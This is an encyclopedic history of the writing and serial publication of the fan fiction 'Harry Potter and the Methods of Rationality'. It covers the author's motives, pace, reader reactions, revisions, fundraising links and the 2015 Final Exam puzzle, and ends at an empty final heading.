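# Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality: how it was written and published, 2010–2015

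## The first nine months: a fan fiction by "Less Wrong", 2010

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, usually shortened to HPMOR, is a novel-length work of fan fiction by the American writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, set in the world of J. K. Rowling's Harry Potter books. In fan fiction, readers write new stories about another author's characters and world, usually without charging for them. Yudkowsky published HPMOR online in instalments from 28 February 2010 to 14 March 2015. The finished serial has 122 chapters and a little over 660,000 words, and covers one school year.

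In Rowling's originals, which fan writers call canon, the orphaned Harry grows up with his aunt Petunia and her husband, who resent him and hide from him that he is a wizard. In Yudkowsky's version, Petunia marries Michael Verres, an Oxford professor of biochemistry, and the couple bring Harry up on science and science fiction. At eleven Harry arrives at Hogwarts, the school for wizards, and starts running experiments on magic. He runs some with Hermione Granger, his rival in class, and others with Draco Malfoy, the son of a bigoted old family, whom he hopes to win over to the scientific method. The other characters are also cleverer than Rowling's. Yudkowsky explains why in *More Info*, a page on the serial's website. He writes, "You can't make Frodo a Jedi without giving Sauron the Death Star," meaning that any change that strengthens the hero has to make the hero's troubles worse.

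The serial first appeared on FanFiction.Net, a large free archive where writers upload stories one chapter at a time. Readers can follow a story to get alerts about new chapters, and they can leave public comments, called reviews, on any chapter. Yudkowsky told newcomers in his preface that they could review without logging in and should give up if they still disliked the story after chapter 10. The preface is reproduced in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a page on the fan history wiki Fanlore. Writers can also overwrite a chapter long after posting it. Yudkowsky did so, often because reviewers had complained, and he warned in *More Info* that early reviews might no longer match the text.

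In 2010 Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a small nonprofit concerned with the long-term risks of artificial intelligence. He had spent about two years writing blog posts on how people reason and how they go wrong. Those posts, known as the Sequences, were the core of LessWrong, the forum he founded in 2009, and he took his pen name, "Less Wrong", from it. On 6 April 2010, five weeks after the first chapter appeared, a user of the link-sharing site MetaFilter posted the story under Yudkowsky's real name, in a thread titled *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (2010). When someone asked whether this was outing him, the poster replied that Yudkowsky had already mentioned the story on his blog.

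### Why he wrote it

Yudkowsky has given several accounts of why he wrote the story, and they don't quite agree. The earliest are in the notes he posted with the chapters. In the note to chapter 18, about two months in, he said he had started partly to prove to himself that he could still write thousands of words a day if the work was easier than the book on rationality he had gotten stuck on. In another early note, he said his top priority was to have fun writing again.

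Five years later, he gave a different emphasis in an interview for Vice's *The Harry Potter Fan Fiction Author Who Wants to Make Everyone* (2015). He said he had been reading a lot of Harry Potter fan fiction when the plot "spontaneously burped itself into existence inside my mind". He added that if he had to rationalize it afterward, he would say that Rowling's world offers a lot to a curious thinker and that many potential readers already know it. In *HPMOR: The (Probably) Untold Lore*, he told his friend Gretta (2025) that rationalizing means making up reasons for things, and complained that calling this "rationalization" is like calling lying "truthization". So the ready-made audience probably shouldn't count as one of his reasons for starting.

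The story was also meant to teach. Yudkowsky's "Rule of Rationalist Fiction", also in *More Info*, requires a hero who wins by thinking in patterns that a reader could in principle learn and use. A born genius who produces gadgets by some opaque process does not qualify. In one author's note, he asked readers to blog and tweet about the story and directed them to the Sequences, "the true existence of which this fic is but a shadow".

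The last and most ambitious account is in *Author's Note 119*, where Yudkowsky (2015) mentions in passing that a Harry Potter fan fiction was a good way to recruit International Mathematical Olympiad competitors to his institute's AI research. Yet in the same note he calls the serial "a wacky fanfiction I was doing in my downtime". Recruitment seems unlikely to have been his reason for starting in February 2010. That year he deleted a mention of Friendly AI (his term at the time for AI whose goals are safe for humanity) from a LessWrong post about the story, saying he felt strongly about not mixing the subject into the fic. Someone with a long-term plan to recruit might have done the same. But the notes written closest to the time describe a stuck writer who wanted to enjoy himself, and they deserve the most weight on why he began. Teaching and recruitment better explain why he kept going.

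### The other book

Yudkowsky had bogged down on a nonfiction book about rationality. He had written the Sequences intending to turn them into a book, but found that he wrote very slowly without the steady feedback he got from blogging. To speed up, he had someone sit beside him while he wrote. One volunteer's presence was enough for him to beat his daily word record for the book, and he asked the volunteer back for several more days.

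These helpers sat with Yudkowsky while he worked on the book. He wrote HPMOR in his off hours, and the arrangement slowed it down. In the chapter 18 note, which Fanlore preserves, he apologised for the slower pace, explaining that pair writing had greatly increased his productivity on the book and left him less writing energy for the story. He added that reviews begging him to update did work on him.

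Test readers later found the book drafts unexciting, and Yudkowsky came to suspect that writing the first 63 chapters of HPMOR had used up whatever made his writing good. This is only a guess, since nobody can say how the drafts would have turned out if he had never begun the serial. But he had described a similar trade-off as it was happening in 2010, when the book was taking energy from the fiction. His institute briefly hired two other writers to finish the book, without success.

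### The pace

Chapter 1 went up on 28 February 2010, and chapter 8 was out by 31 March. In his note to chapter 9, Yudkowsky set 3 April as the date for chapter 10 and offered to tell the entire plot to anyone who guessed, before then, what the last line of chapter 9 referred to. All ten chapters were online when the MetaFilter thread opened on 6 April. Chapter 18 appeared after about two months, which would put chapter 20 in May.

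For the rest of the year the best evidence is his own summary. HPMOR went fast at first, Yudkowsky wrote in March 2015, with 365,000 words in nine months, and then slowed enormously after chapter 63. Nine months from the end of February is the end of November, so chapter 63 belongs at about that date. The arithmetic is then simple:

| Stretch | Words | Days | Words per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February to late November 2010 | 365,000 | about 273 | about 1,300 |
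| Late November 2010 to 14 March 2015 | about 295,000 | about 1,570 | about 190 |

More than half of the serial appeared in the first seventh or so of its run, and afterwards he published about a seventh as many words per day. He later blamed fixed posting dates and his own rising standards, among other things. These averages of published text don't show how many hours he worked, and the later one covers long silences broken by bursts of posting. The first 63 chapters average some 5,800 words each, a little more than the later ones, so the early speed didn't come from posting shorter chapters.

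Part of the explanation is that he had outlines and had written some later scenes in advance, as he told Gretta. He had drafted Hermione's death line by line long before he reached it, though he had to rewrite such scenes when he got to them. He improvised other parts. He wrote the plots around the Time-Turner, a device that sends its user back a few hours, in short, connected sessions, keeping each plot in his head without charts. He pointed out that this is easier than it looks, because readers had to consider every theory the clues allowed, while he had to keep track of only his own version.

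He also had to change some of his plans because the characters would not have gone along with them. In the long prison break that ends the fast stretch of 2010, he had planned for Harry to escape on a rocket without any other help. When he came to write the scene, he realized that Harry would certainly die and would know it, so he had to think of something else.

### Early readers

The MetaFilter thread is a fair sample of how people new to the story reacted. One commenter thought it glorious and had friends who would have said exactly what Harry says on first seeing magic. Another was amused but felt that ten chapters was a lot for one joke. A third accused the author of sucking the fun out of the room. Much of the thread then turned into an argument about whether death is bad, which had more to do with Yudkowsky's reputation than with the story.

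Harry Potter fans could be much harsher. Members of Dark Lord Potter, a fan fiction forum, prided themselves on brutal criticism. A thread on HPMOR opened there on 9 March 2010, when the serial was nine days old. Yudkowsky joked about the forum in his note to chapter 8, and the joke was poorly received. One member, who had been enjoying the story as a guilty pleasure, immediately cut its score from four out of five to three. The joke was gone from the chapter by 2 April.

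Matters got worse on 12 July, when a forum member with the username Silens Cursor posted a private exchange with Yudkowsky. Silens Cursor had written to him with criticisms, mostly of the characters, and invited him to the forum for advice. Yudkowsky had declined and called the forum a cesspit. About six hours after the exchange was posted, Yudkowsky complained in the thread that publishing a private message broke the ordinary rules of the internet. Another member accused Silens Cursor of having boasted in the forum's chat that he would lure Yudkowsky in for a bashing.

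Behind the abuse was a real disagreement about what magic is for. Yudkowsky had given Transfiguration, which turns one thing into another, strict rules based on the physical properties of objects. One forum member objected that if physics governs the spell, a quill should turn into a leaf more easily than into a pen, because a quill and a leaf have similar mass and density. If magic works on ideas, the pen should be easier, since quills and pens are both for writing. On this view, Yudkowsky had replaced a magical world with one that was bound to yield to Harry's methods, and so had removed the difficulty that made the premise interesting. The MetaFilter commenter with the excitable friends gave the obvious reply, that Rowling hid her wizards inside the real world, so it is reasonable to ask how the real world would react to them. That justifies Harry's questions, but it doesn't really answer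 the complaint that Yudkowsky had rigged the magic to suit Harry.

Other critics found Harry insufferable and thought he was a mouthpiece for Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had partly guarded against this criticism by warning in his preface that not everything Harry does is a lesson in wisdom. LessWrong's wiki entry on the story puts Harry's skill at roughly that of Yudkowsky at eighteen, "massively flawed but still pretty darned impressive". Some fans also objected that the serial was a long advertisement for Yudkowsky's forum and employer, and that he had not read Rowling's later books.

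The critics were right about the tone, and Yudkowsky has said so. In chapter 19 Professor Quirrell, who teaches defence against dark magic, has a group of older students overpower Harry and makes him beg before calling them off. Many readers couldn't understand why a mostly comic story included such a scene. Yudkowsky told Gretta that those who complained of mood whiplash "were simply correct". He had assumed everyone would realise that Quirrell was the villain Voldemort in disguise, as in Rowling's first book, and would read the scene with dread, but many readers had not realised this.

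Fanlore's article gives the Dark Lord Potter quarrel a great deal of space, but that doesn't show how common the hostility was, since people who join a forum to savage stories are no more typical of readers than people who leave friendly reviews. The serial had more than 5,000 reviews by mid-July 2010, so it was clearly holding a large audience. Daniel D. Snyder reported in The Atlantic in 2011 that the fan fiction community was in an uproar, with readers both condemning and praising a treatment of canon that was either "blasphemous" or "brilliant". He also quoted the science fiction novelist David Brin, who called the serial "a terrific series".

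### The revisions of 2012

Two years later, Yudkowsky went back to the early chapters because readers had started making printed copies and he wanted to improve the text before more copies circulated. In *Progress Report*, Yudkowsky (2012) told readers on 1 June that he was not rewriting the chapters. He had written chapters 1 to 20 before the characters settled in his mind, and they contained basic mistakes that he now knew how to fix.

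Most of the changes were small, but three chapters needed more. In chapter 6 the tension rose too fast and with too little warning, and Harry's quarrel with Professor McGonagall, the teacher who introduces him to the magical world, looked too much like a win for him. Yudkowsky thought it a major flaw of the whole work that Harry doesn't lose badly until chapter 10, so he had to at least keep Harry from winning too much before then. Chapter 7 contained the most notorious lines in the serial, in which the eleven-year-old Draco threatens a younger girl with sexual violence. Some readers had found the scene powerful and others had nearly stopped reading. Yudkowsky decided to tone the conversation down further because several parents had told him they meant to give the story to their children, and because the Draco of the later chapters would not talk that way. Chapter 9 included a version of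 the *Ghostbusters* theme that many people loved and many hated, and he wasn't sure the story needed "the extra variance".

By 1 July the new versions were up. Yudkowsky expected many readers to prefer the originals, but he believed the old chapters had been scaring some people away. He admitted that he couldn't check this with FanFiction.Net's statistics. He wrote that he was willing to lose readers over something major, but not over something minor.

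The same update put chapters 1 to 17 into British English. Fans use the term "Britpicking" for removing Americanisms from a story set in Britain. Yudkowsky had asked for British readers after some bad experiences with Americans working from internet guides. These readers collected corrections to chapters 1 to 37 in a thread on the HPMOR section of Reddit, where a user named noking compiled them into a single page. The preface that Fanlore copied still lists the corrections as finished only up to chapter 17.

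## The years of long gaps, 2011–2014

Yudkowsky posted the first 63 chapters in nine months and the next 14 in another nine. He then stopped for half a year. Between September 2011 and the end of January 2015, he published 26 chapters in six batches. Measured from first chapter to last, the batches together took up little more than three of those 41 months.

| Chapters | Posted | Gap before |
|---|---|---|
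| 77 | Late August or early September 2011 | |
| 78–85 | 11 March to about 17 April 2012 | Just over 6 months |
| 86–87 | Mid-December to 21 December 2012 | 8 months |
| 88–98 | About 29 June to 27 August 2013 | Just over 6 months |
| 99–101 | December 2013, probably between the 7th and the 11th | 3½ months |
| 102 | 25 July 2014 | 7½ months |
| 103 | 28 January 2015 | 6 months |

Yudkowsky announced many of these dates beforehand and may not have kept to them all, but there is independent evidence for some. Chapter 77 was the newest when LessWrong readers opened *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, part 9* (2011) on 9 September, and it came out nearly four months before Christmas, according to TV Tropes' *Trivia / Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Yudkowsky had announced 14 August 2013 for chapter 97, and in HPMOR's *Author's Note Ch. 97* he calls 15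 August "tomorrow". The LessWrong user Vaniver (2013) invited comments on chapter 98 the day after its target date, in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, part 27*. The dates for chapters 85, 88 and 99 are less certain because Yudkowsky gave only a plan or a choice of days.

An error of a few days wouldn't change which gap was the longest. It was the eight months from April to December 2012, between chapters 85 and 86. The wait for chapter 102 comes a fairly close second, but he could have made it much shorter. He had finished that chapter by 1 March 2014 and kept it for the summer, because he expected to need a long time for the final arc. (An arc is a run of chapters that tells one stretch of the plot.)

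### Holding chapters back

Yudkowsky began keeping finished chapters in reserve in the winter of 2011. According to the dated updates that follow HPMOR's *Author's Notes, Ch. 81*, he had finished chapter 78 by Christmas Day, at more than 17,000 words, but it ended on a cliffhanger and he wanted to have chapter 79 ready too. He finished that one three days later, and was so encouraged that he decided to try to write the whole arc before posting any of it. By mid-January he was on chapter 81 and still revising the earlier ones, which is easier before anyone has read them.

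Some readers took this badly. Yudkowsky was surprised at how many thought he was sitting on the chapters "like some sort of evil hoardy dragon". He told them each rude demand felt like a small jolt of pain. A day later, after receiving many kind messages, he said the messages had given him the strength to hold out until the arc was properly finished. He also advised other fan fiction writers never to mention completed chapters unless they were very thick-skinned.

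In the end he began posting on 11 March 2012 with chapter 85 still unwritten, and he couldn't get the version he wanted to work. He posted a different ending, partly because he didn't want to leave readers at a very gloomy point for months, and replaced it in December. Even the chapters he had already written needed a lot of last-minute editing. In HPMOR's *Author's Notes, Ch. 85* (2012), he explained that he was posting about once a week because posting a chapter every three days at the end of the previous arc had exhausted him.

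For the next arc, Yudkowsky moved from Word to Scrivener, a program for writing novels, and tried plotting every scene before drafting. By 1 July 2012 he had a plan that ran to chapter 91, though he still meant to check each scene for tension, goals and conflicts. He said he was testing the hypothesis that the writing would then go fast. The result was inconclusive at best. He found Scrivener "definitely helpful", but the arc seems to have run longer than planned, since it ended with chapter 98, and chapter 86 alone took him until December. By 1 October he had written 15,000 words of that chapter and still had scenes to go. Much of it was dialogue, which he said took him far longer to write than action.

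He was more dependable about telling readers when to expect a chapter. From 2012 the serial's website, hpmor.com, offered email alerts, and he usually announced the hour as well as the day of a new chapter so that people would stop reloading the page. He postponed Chapter 78 from its Friday slot because someone pointed out that the SAT, the American college entrance exam, was the next morning. In June 2013 he moved an update from Sunday at 7 pm Pacific time to Saturday at 5 pm, to spare readers on the East Coast a sleepless night before work.

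During the gaps, starting in June 2012, Yudkowsky posted a note on the first of most months to say how much he had written. He first called these notes "Progress Updates", but people kept expecting new chapters, so by September he had renamed them "Progress Reports". A typical report has a word count, an apology, some recommended fan fiction and the exact time of the next report.

### Where the time went

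The reports from 2012 are mostly about other work. Early that year Yudkowsky was helping his colleague Anna Salamon and Julia Galef, who was well known among scientific skeptics, start the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches practical reasoning at workshops. He put nearly everything else aside to write teaching material for its first camp in May. A week-long camp followed in July, a month in which he had two days for HPMOR, and a summer school for mathematically gifted teenagers followed in August.

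With the camps over, Yudkowsky hoped for more regular hours, but he started a new series of essays on LessWrong, promising at least three a week, and fell behind. In his report on HPMOR for 1 November, he said he usually tried to keep one full day a month for the story, the day before the report was due, but had lost even that day. The rest of the time, he said, he hadn't been able to work on it for more than 30 minutes at a time.

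In 2013 workshops on the mathematics of AI replaced the camps as a demand on Yudkowsky's time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as the Singularity Institute was now called, ran the workshops, and he took part. By 1 April he had written about 15,300 words of chapters 88 to 90, working relatively fast on the few days he could write. Then a three-week workshop "ate my existence", as he put it in HPMOR's *Progress Report, May 1st, 2013* (2013), and he made little progress that month.

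Another workshop, from 8 to 14 July, fell in the middle of that summer's run of chapters. Yudkowsky liked to rest before and after these events, so he knew he would have to slow down. According to the notes collected with HPMOR's *Author's Notes Ch. 94* (2013), he had been "updating like heck" to get readers to a less gloomy place first. If he started on 29 June as planned, he posted six chapters in about a week. By 1 October he felt "fairly burned" and had written 739 words of the next update.

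He also had a sleep disorder that gave him a day of about 24½ hours. His bedtime moved later until it passed sunrise, and he then lost several days moving it back to the evening. In his note to chapter 98, he reported that a medical research company had found that taking melatonin much earlier in the evening fixed the problem. He never blamed the disorder for the gaps, and it can't explain much of them, since the second-longest came after he had the fix.

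### Paid time and the million-dollar offer

A gap usually ended when his employer decided to let him write during working hours. Chapters 86 and 87 came out of a single week of full-time work in December 2012. The institute gave him more time in June 2013, before chapters 88 to 98, and again that December for chapters 99 to 101. Of chapters 86 to 102, only the last appeared without such help, though he had drafted parts of the others in his own time.

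MIRI, an AI research nonprofit, had a clear interest in paying for Harry Potter fan fiction, because the author's notes brought its appeals to a large audience. In December 2012 Yudkowsky asked any "math supergenius" who wanted to save the world to get in touch. The following August, MIRI ran a fundraiser whose backers would match up to $200,000 in donations. With a day to go, he announced that it stood at $150,063 and that giving $70,000 would put someone eighth on the all-time list of donors. In HPMOR's *Author’s Note, Ch. 99-101*, he relayed an offer by the investor Peter Thiel to match another $250,000, with triple matching for new major donors.

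Yudkowsky gave CFAR at least as much space, advertising its workshops and job openings and asking for volunteers to try out its lessons, preferably people who hadn't read his Sequences. In 2012 CFAR offered $50 for any suggested exercise that looked worth testing and $500 for any it adopted. The fundraising totals include all donors, so they don't show how much came from HPMOR readers.

Yudkowsky tied the story's pace to donations. In a comment quoted on Fanlore, he asked about a $10,000 gift to the Singularity Institute so that he could work out how close HPMOR was to its "4-day update threshold". In March 2012 he offered to post every two days until he ran out of chapters if someone gave $1.6 million to launch what became CFAR, though he said he didn't expect anyone to.

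Unlike these offers, which would only have released chapters he had already written sooner, the one he made that December would have given him more time to write. In the note to chapter 86 of HPMOR, he said that if readers gave CFAR a total of $1 million, he would work on the story full-time until it was finished. CFAR didn't pay him, but his employer thought CFAR's work was important enough to agree to this. Donations evidently never reached $1 million, because he kept writing in short stretches. A year later, CFAR's fundraiser had brought in $47,840 of the $150,000 it was seeking.

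Some fans already thought Yudkowsky was exploiting Rowling's characters, and offers like these strengthened their argument. He acknowledged that Rowling had ruled out commercial use, but argued that if FanFiction.Net could run advertisements beside the stories, a writer could surely publish a story faster when a charity met its fundraising target. He promised to withdraw the request if Rowling or the site objected. This is a reasonable defence of the CFAR offers, but a weaker one for gifts to the Singularity Institute, which paid his salary.

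### A month in North Carolina

Yudkowsky had once thought that the important thing was to begin, because work could then continue. By March 2014 he thought it was to find "solid uninterrupted weeks", but he had been getting a couple of hours here and there. On 1 June, in *Progress Report, Jun 2014*, Yudkowsky (2014) told readers that he had nothing new written. He asked whether anyone could lend him and his partner a quiet holiday home for three or four weeks. He wanted solitude, two bedrooms and a large shower, and could do without good internet. In return he offered one of the last cameos, a minor character named after the lender. He soon added that he had an excellent offer.

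An anonymous reader arranged a remote house near Wilkesboro, North Carolina, from 26 August to 25 September, and MIRI agreed to let him spend the month on nothing but HPMOR. He aimed to draft the whole final arc there. The reports collected with Yudkowsky (2014), in *Progress Report, Nov 2014*, and those that followed give these counts for the last chapters of the serial:

| Report | Words drafted | Words per day since the last report |
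|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2014 | 11,075 | |
| 12 September | 37,000 | About 2,400 |
| 1 October | 66,650 | About 2,300, if he stopped on 25 September |
| 1 November | 72,000 | About 170 |
| 1 December | 76,800 | About 160 |
| Late January 2015 | 90,610 | About 240 |

The word counts aren't fully comparable, since the later ones include the short chapter 103 and the earlier ones may not. But the rate for early September fits Yudkowsky's claim at the time, typed in the waiting room of an urgent care clinic, that he was writing fast enough to produce a 100,000-word novel every 40 days.

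The house also led to his best-documented wrong forecast, that the story would end in 2014. After chapter 101 he had said only that he "fondly" hoped to finish before the end of that year, according to a reader who quoted him on the Straight Dope message board. On 1 July 2014, with the month away arranged, he wrote that the story was "clearly on track" to end that year. Later that month, in HPMOR's *Author's Notes, Ch. 102* (2014), he put the probability at more than 50%.

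He had lowered it "significantly" by 1 September, because MIRI would be very busy when he got back. By 1 October he had written chapters 103 to 115, but he had little hope of posting any of the arc before the new year. HPMOR's *Progress Report, Dec 2014* (2014) gave February as the planned start. The draft was complete by late January, when Yudkowsky (2015) announced in *Author’s Note, Ch. 103* that the final arc would run from 15 February to 14 March.

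Yudkowsky missed his forecast by about ten weeks. In July he had correctly expected the first draft to be the hard part and revision to be routine, but he wrongly assumed he could finish the draft within the month. He came home with five chapters still to write, roughly a quarter of the arc's words, and they took him four months in ordinary working conditions. He had given the forecast little better than even odds, so the error was not outrageous. He had also given a 75% chance that chapter 97 would appear on 14 August 2013 and a more than 50% chance that chapter 102 would appear in July 2014, and both did.

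### Why he slowed down

On 10 March 2015, four days before the story ended, Yudkowsky listed four mistakes he had made. He had let the pleasure of reading reviews replace the reward of writing well. He had tried to commit to chapter dates, which he thought was good for impatient readers but very bad for his enjoyment. He had begun to hold the story to higher standards. He had also got bogged down in the foreshadowing he had to fulfil, some of it written when he was less skilled.

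The list omits lack of time, which he complained of in nearly every report from 2012 to 2014. When chapter 86 appeared, he attributed 70% of the delay to not having enough hours and 30% to the chapter itself, which was full of fiddly developments that had to happen before the next arc. The North Carolina figures also suggest that lack of time slowed him down. He wrote about fourteen times as fast in September 2014 as in October, though the story, his standards and the loose ends were the same.

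But he also had a job in 2010, when he published about seven times as fast. He probably had more spare time then, before the camps and workshops, but seven times as much seems unlikely.

The old notes offer some evidence of the four mistakes, and the strongest concerns the plot. Yudkowsky wrote the arc that followed chapter 63 so that the last line of chapter 78 would make sense to readers. As he was finishing it, he realised that a single event, in which someone repeatedly erases Hermione's memory, would have been enough, and that he could have put it at the end of chapter 63. By his own account, then, much of what he wrote in 2011 was a detour, from which he drew the lesson "never divert".

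Yudkowsky's standards were rising at about the same time. In March 2012 he was surprised that readers liked passages of chapter 78 that he had found awkward. He suspected that he could write a lot faster if he could believe them, because he would rewrite less and enjoy writing more.

The evidence that reviews slowed him down is weaker. He said in January 2012 that readers' kind words were what made writing rewarding, which fits his later diagnosis but doesn't show that they delayed his work.

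Schedules, which he called a worse mistake than reading reviews, look like the weakest of the four. A deadline did spoil his plan for chapter 85, but his fixed dates mostly applied to chapters he had already written or nearly written. During the long gaps, the only regular deadline was the monthly report. In September 2014 he added an extra report, on the 12th, to give himself an incentive, and that month was the most productive one recorded in these reports.

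The two sets of explanations fit together if the mistakes changed what kind of time Yudkowsky needed. In 2010 he could write the story in the evenings, for fun. By 2014 he was saying that a first draft took "unbroken concentration", and a higher standard and a mass of unfinished plot would explain much of that need. After that, half-hours were of little use to him, and he made progress when MIRI gave him whole weeks. He came close to this view in March 2015, when he wrote that any future fiction must take less energy and must not come out of his "real work" budget.

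He resolved to aim lower next time, publish without a schedule, and choose an open-ended plot. He would foreshadow only hidden facts, which characters could discover at any point, and never specific future events. He also considered writing something with even less prestige than Harry Potter fan fiction, such as erotic romance, so that he would not instinctively take it seriously.

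## The Final Exam and the Pi Day ending, 2015

By late January 2015 Yudkowsky had drafted the last arc, so its release dates no longer depended on how fast he could write. On 28 January he announced that chapters 104 to 120 would start on 15 February at 5 p.m. Pacific time and finish on 14 March at 9 a.m. The draft was 88,310 words long, more than an eighth of the serial, and he had already edited most of it.

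He kept to both dates. Readers opened a new discussion thread almost every time he posted, and LessWrong's *HPMOR (discussion & meta)* lists when each one began:

| Chapters | Thread opened (Pacific time) |
|---|---|
| 104 | 15 February |
| 105–107 | 16 February |
| 108 | 20 February |
| 109 | 23 February |
| 110 | 24 February |
| 111 and 112 | 25 February |
| 113 | 28 February |
| 114–115 | 3 March |
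| 116 | 4 March |
| 117 | 8 March |
| 118 | 9 March |
| 119 | 10 March |
| 120 | 12 March |
| 121 | 13 March |
| 122 | 14 March |

Yudkowsky published 19 chapters in four weeks, after 26 in the previous 41 months. In January he expected to end with chapter 120, by the end of February he was promising 121, and he finished with 122. The closing date never changed, so he probably split chapters while editing. Chapters 114 and 115 look like one such split, since they are parts I and II of "Shut Up and Do The Impossible".

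### Sixty hours

Chapter 113 went up around noon on 28 February, five years to the day after chapter 1. Professor Quirrell has revealed himself as Voldemort and has a new body. He knows of a prophecy that Harry will tear apart the stars, which he takes to mean the end of the world. He has therefore made Harry swear a magically binding vow not to risk destroying the world, and has brought Hermione back from the dead. He still means to kill Harry, but first he offers to spare people Harry cares about in exchange for any magical secrets Harry can tell him.

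The chapter stopped there, and Yudkowsky told readers that this was their final exam. deenaik's *hpmor / data /processed /chapters.json* reproduces the full text of the challenge. Harry stands naked in a graveyard, holding only his wand, in front of Voldemort and 36 of his followers, the Death Eaters. Readers had 60 hours, until 12:01 a.m. Pacific time on Tuesday 3 March, to find a way for him to escape immediate death. The story would go on if someone posted a workable answer; otherwise, readers would get "a shorter and sadder ending".

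Yudkowsky set six conditions:

- Harry must save himself. Everyone who might help him thinks he is at a Quidditch match.
- He can use only abilities the story has already shown him to have.
- Voldemort is evil, and no argument will change what he wants.
- If Harry raises his wand, or speaks in anything but Parseltongue (the language of snakes), the Death Eaters will fire at once.
- Harry can't count on the Time-Turner if he would need help from a time traveller to reach it.
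- Nobody can lie in Parseltongue.

Within those limits, Yudkowsky wrote, Harry could solve the problem "the way YOU would solve it" and could think of anything a reader was able to explain exactly. His reason was what he called Vinge's Principle, that anyone who knows exactly what a very smart mind would do must be at least that smart. Asking what a perfect rationalist would do in Harry's place is therefore no more helpful to a reader than asking what to do. For the same reason, he would not accept that Harry should talk Voldemort into letting him "out of the box" unless the reader could provide the words Harry would use. The phrase alludes to the AI-box experiment, a game in which one player, as an imprisoned AI, tries to persuade the other to release it.

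### The dry run

Yudkowsky had done this before in part 5 of an earlier story, *Three Worlds Collide*, where readers had to solve a problem or see the story end sadly. He ran a milder version in HPMOR in March 2012, when readers tried to work out, before chapter 81 appeared, how Harry would rescue Hermione at her trial. In the notes to that chapter on HPMOR's website, he admitted that he had intended it as a dry run for a serious puzzle later.

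Yudkowsky was "amazed" that readers had collectively found every element of Harry's solution except that he would pay money and that he would frighten the Dementor (one of the creatures that guard the wizards' prison) rather than destroy it. He thought readers could have worked out even the money by looking up the psychologist Philip Tetlock's experiment on taboo tradeoffs and then rereading part of chapter 26. He worried that the real chapter had been an anticlimax after so many inventive suggestions, and said he would poll LessWrong readers before deciding whether to repeat the exercise.

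He also noticed that many people had gone wrong by passing over simple answers for complicated ones and obvious answers for obscure ones, and that some had decided the correct hints were traps. He told them that he did not lie to his readers and that their job was "to outwit the universe, not the author", which was a useful hint for anyone who remembered it in 2015.

The 2012 puzzle had also fallen in exam season, and several readers wrote that obsessing over it had hurt their academic work. This time Yudkowsky added a note asking anyone with real exams to stay out. He argued that with so many people taking part, a few more would hardly change the odds. The same reasoning makes the threat seem less frightening, since one good answer from anybody would save the ending and he already knew how capable his readers were.

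### The answers

FanFiction.Net lets readers post one review per chapter, so Yudkowsky asked each of them to submit one solution as a review of chapter 113. Many people worked out their ideas elsewhere first. The LessWrong thread for the chapter had 508 comments, and readers there urged each other to copy promising answers to FanFiction.Net so Yudkowsky would be sure to see them.

Volunteers put the reviews into a shared spreadsheet of 1,843 entries and summarised each one. They colour-coded original ideas, jokes, answers that broke the rules and reviews with no answer, and grouped recurring ideas into named classes. One column was for entries they wanted Yudkowsky to look at before the deadline. Under the instructions, volunteers were not to mark an answer as breaking the rules just because they found it unconvincing, since that was for Yudkowsky to judge.

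The total is higher than the number of real attempts. Of the first 88 entries, the volunteers marked 22 as containing no solution, and the reviewer gave up on another four.

Most of the serious answers relied on either talking or Transfiguration. In the talking answers, Harry offers to teach Voldemort something, volunteers to analyse the prophecy, or suggests that "the end of the world" might describe something good. The Transfiguration answers mostly used partial Transfiguration, which Harry discovered and which lets him change part of an object instead of the whole. In these he digs a tunnel under his feet, turns Voldemort's blood to poison, or creates a speck of antimatter. Six of those 88 entries are classed as "string through air", in which Harry runs a very thin line from his wand to his enemies. The fourth entry in the whole list is a carbon wire through Voldemort's brain.

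Some LessWrong users proposed detailed solutions. One pointed out that Harry did not need to make a gun, because he could Transfigure a bullet already in flight. Another, who had stayed off the forums to work alone, proposed that Harry trace a line from his wand through his little finger, down his body and along the ground to every Death Eater, and turn a sliver of each one's brain stem to acid. Harry would hold this attack in reserve while he tried to win Voldemort over by promising him a future full of intelligent opponents.

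That reader was following Yudkowsky's advice to avoid online discussion and other people's reviews until chapter 114 came out. One reader objected that two mathematicians together are smarter than the smarter of the two. Another replied that it depends on what you want, because pooling ideas is the better way to secure the good ending but spoils the experience of solving a hard problem yourself, much as a walkthrough helps you finish a game but get less out of it. The good ending was never in much danger, so the advice to work alone did the readership very little harm.

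### How Harry gets out

In chapter 114 Harry talks to buy time while he prepares a Transfiguration.

Harry first tells Voldemort that he may know ways to destroy the world, but that the vow forbids him to reveal them without waking Hermione and asking her. Voldemort compliments him on the tactic and refuses. Next Harry hints that the killing may fail in a particular way, but won't say how. Then he announces that the Dementors will hunt Voldemort forever. Voldemort realises from this that Dementors behave as people expect them to, a valuable secret, and offers to spare one person. Harry picks himself, and Voldemort withdraws the offer. Finally Harry threatens to set off a huge explosion. He can say this in Parseltongue because it is true. He could make a cubic millimetre of antimatter almost instantly.

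Meanwhile Harry is using Transfiguration, which needs no spoken words. The wand must touch the material, and he can't Transfigure air, so he uses a tiny piece of the wand itself. He draws it out into a thread of spider silk less than a tenth of a millimetre across. At that thickness, a cubic millimetre of material makes ten centimetres of thread, which takes him a fraction of a second. He loops the thread around every Death Eater's neck and ties the loops to a central ring with three threads stretched across it. Then he changes the silk into braided carbon nanotubes, which are stronger than steel and cut better. Two more threads drift down over Voldemort's wrists.

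When everything is in place, Harry shrinks the threads across the ring to a quarter of their length. The loops snap tight, beheading the Death Eaters and cutting off both of Voldemort's hands. Harry then fires a stunning spell. Voldemort dodges, but the spell is a secret version that Harry got from one of his teachers, and it swerves in mid-air and hits him.

In chapter 115 Harry puts tourniquets on Voldemort's arms. More than a hundred magical objects anchor Voldemort's soul, one of them on a Pioneer space probe, so killing his body would only set him free. Harry considers torturing Voldemort until he is permanently insane, but decides to do no more harm than he has to.

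Readers had come very close to the answer. By one reader's account, many people suggested nanowires within minutes of chapter 113 appearing, and proposed making them from the wand tip, Harry's leg, the ground or the air. Others hadn't thought of using the wand as raw material and loved the idea. A week later Yudkowsky wrote that he had liked "the power of the Collective Intelligence of /r/hpmor" and wanted to work with it again. He had in mind a novel in which readers would bid on what happens next and the hero would be free to do whatever readers thought was a good idea.

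### Was it fair?

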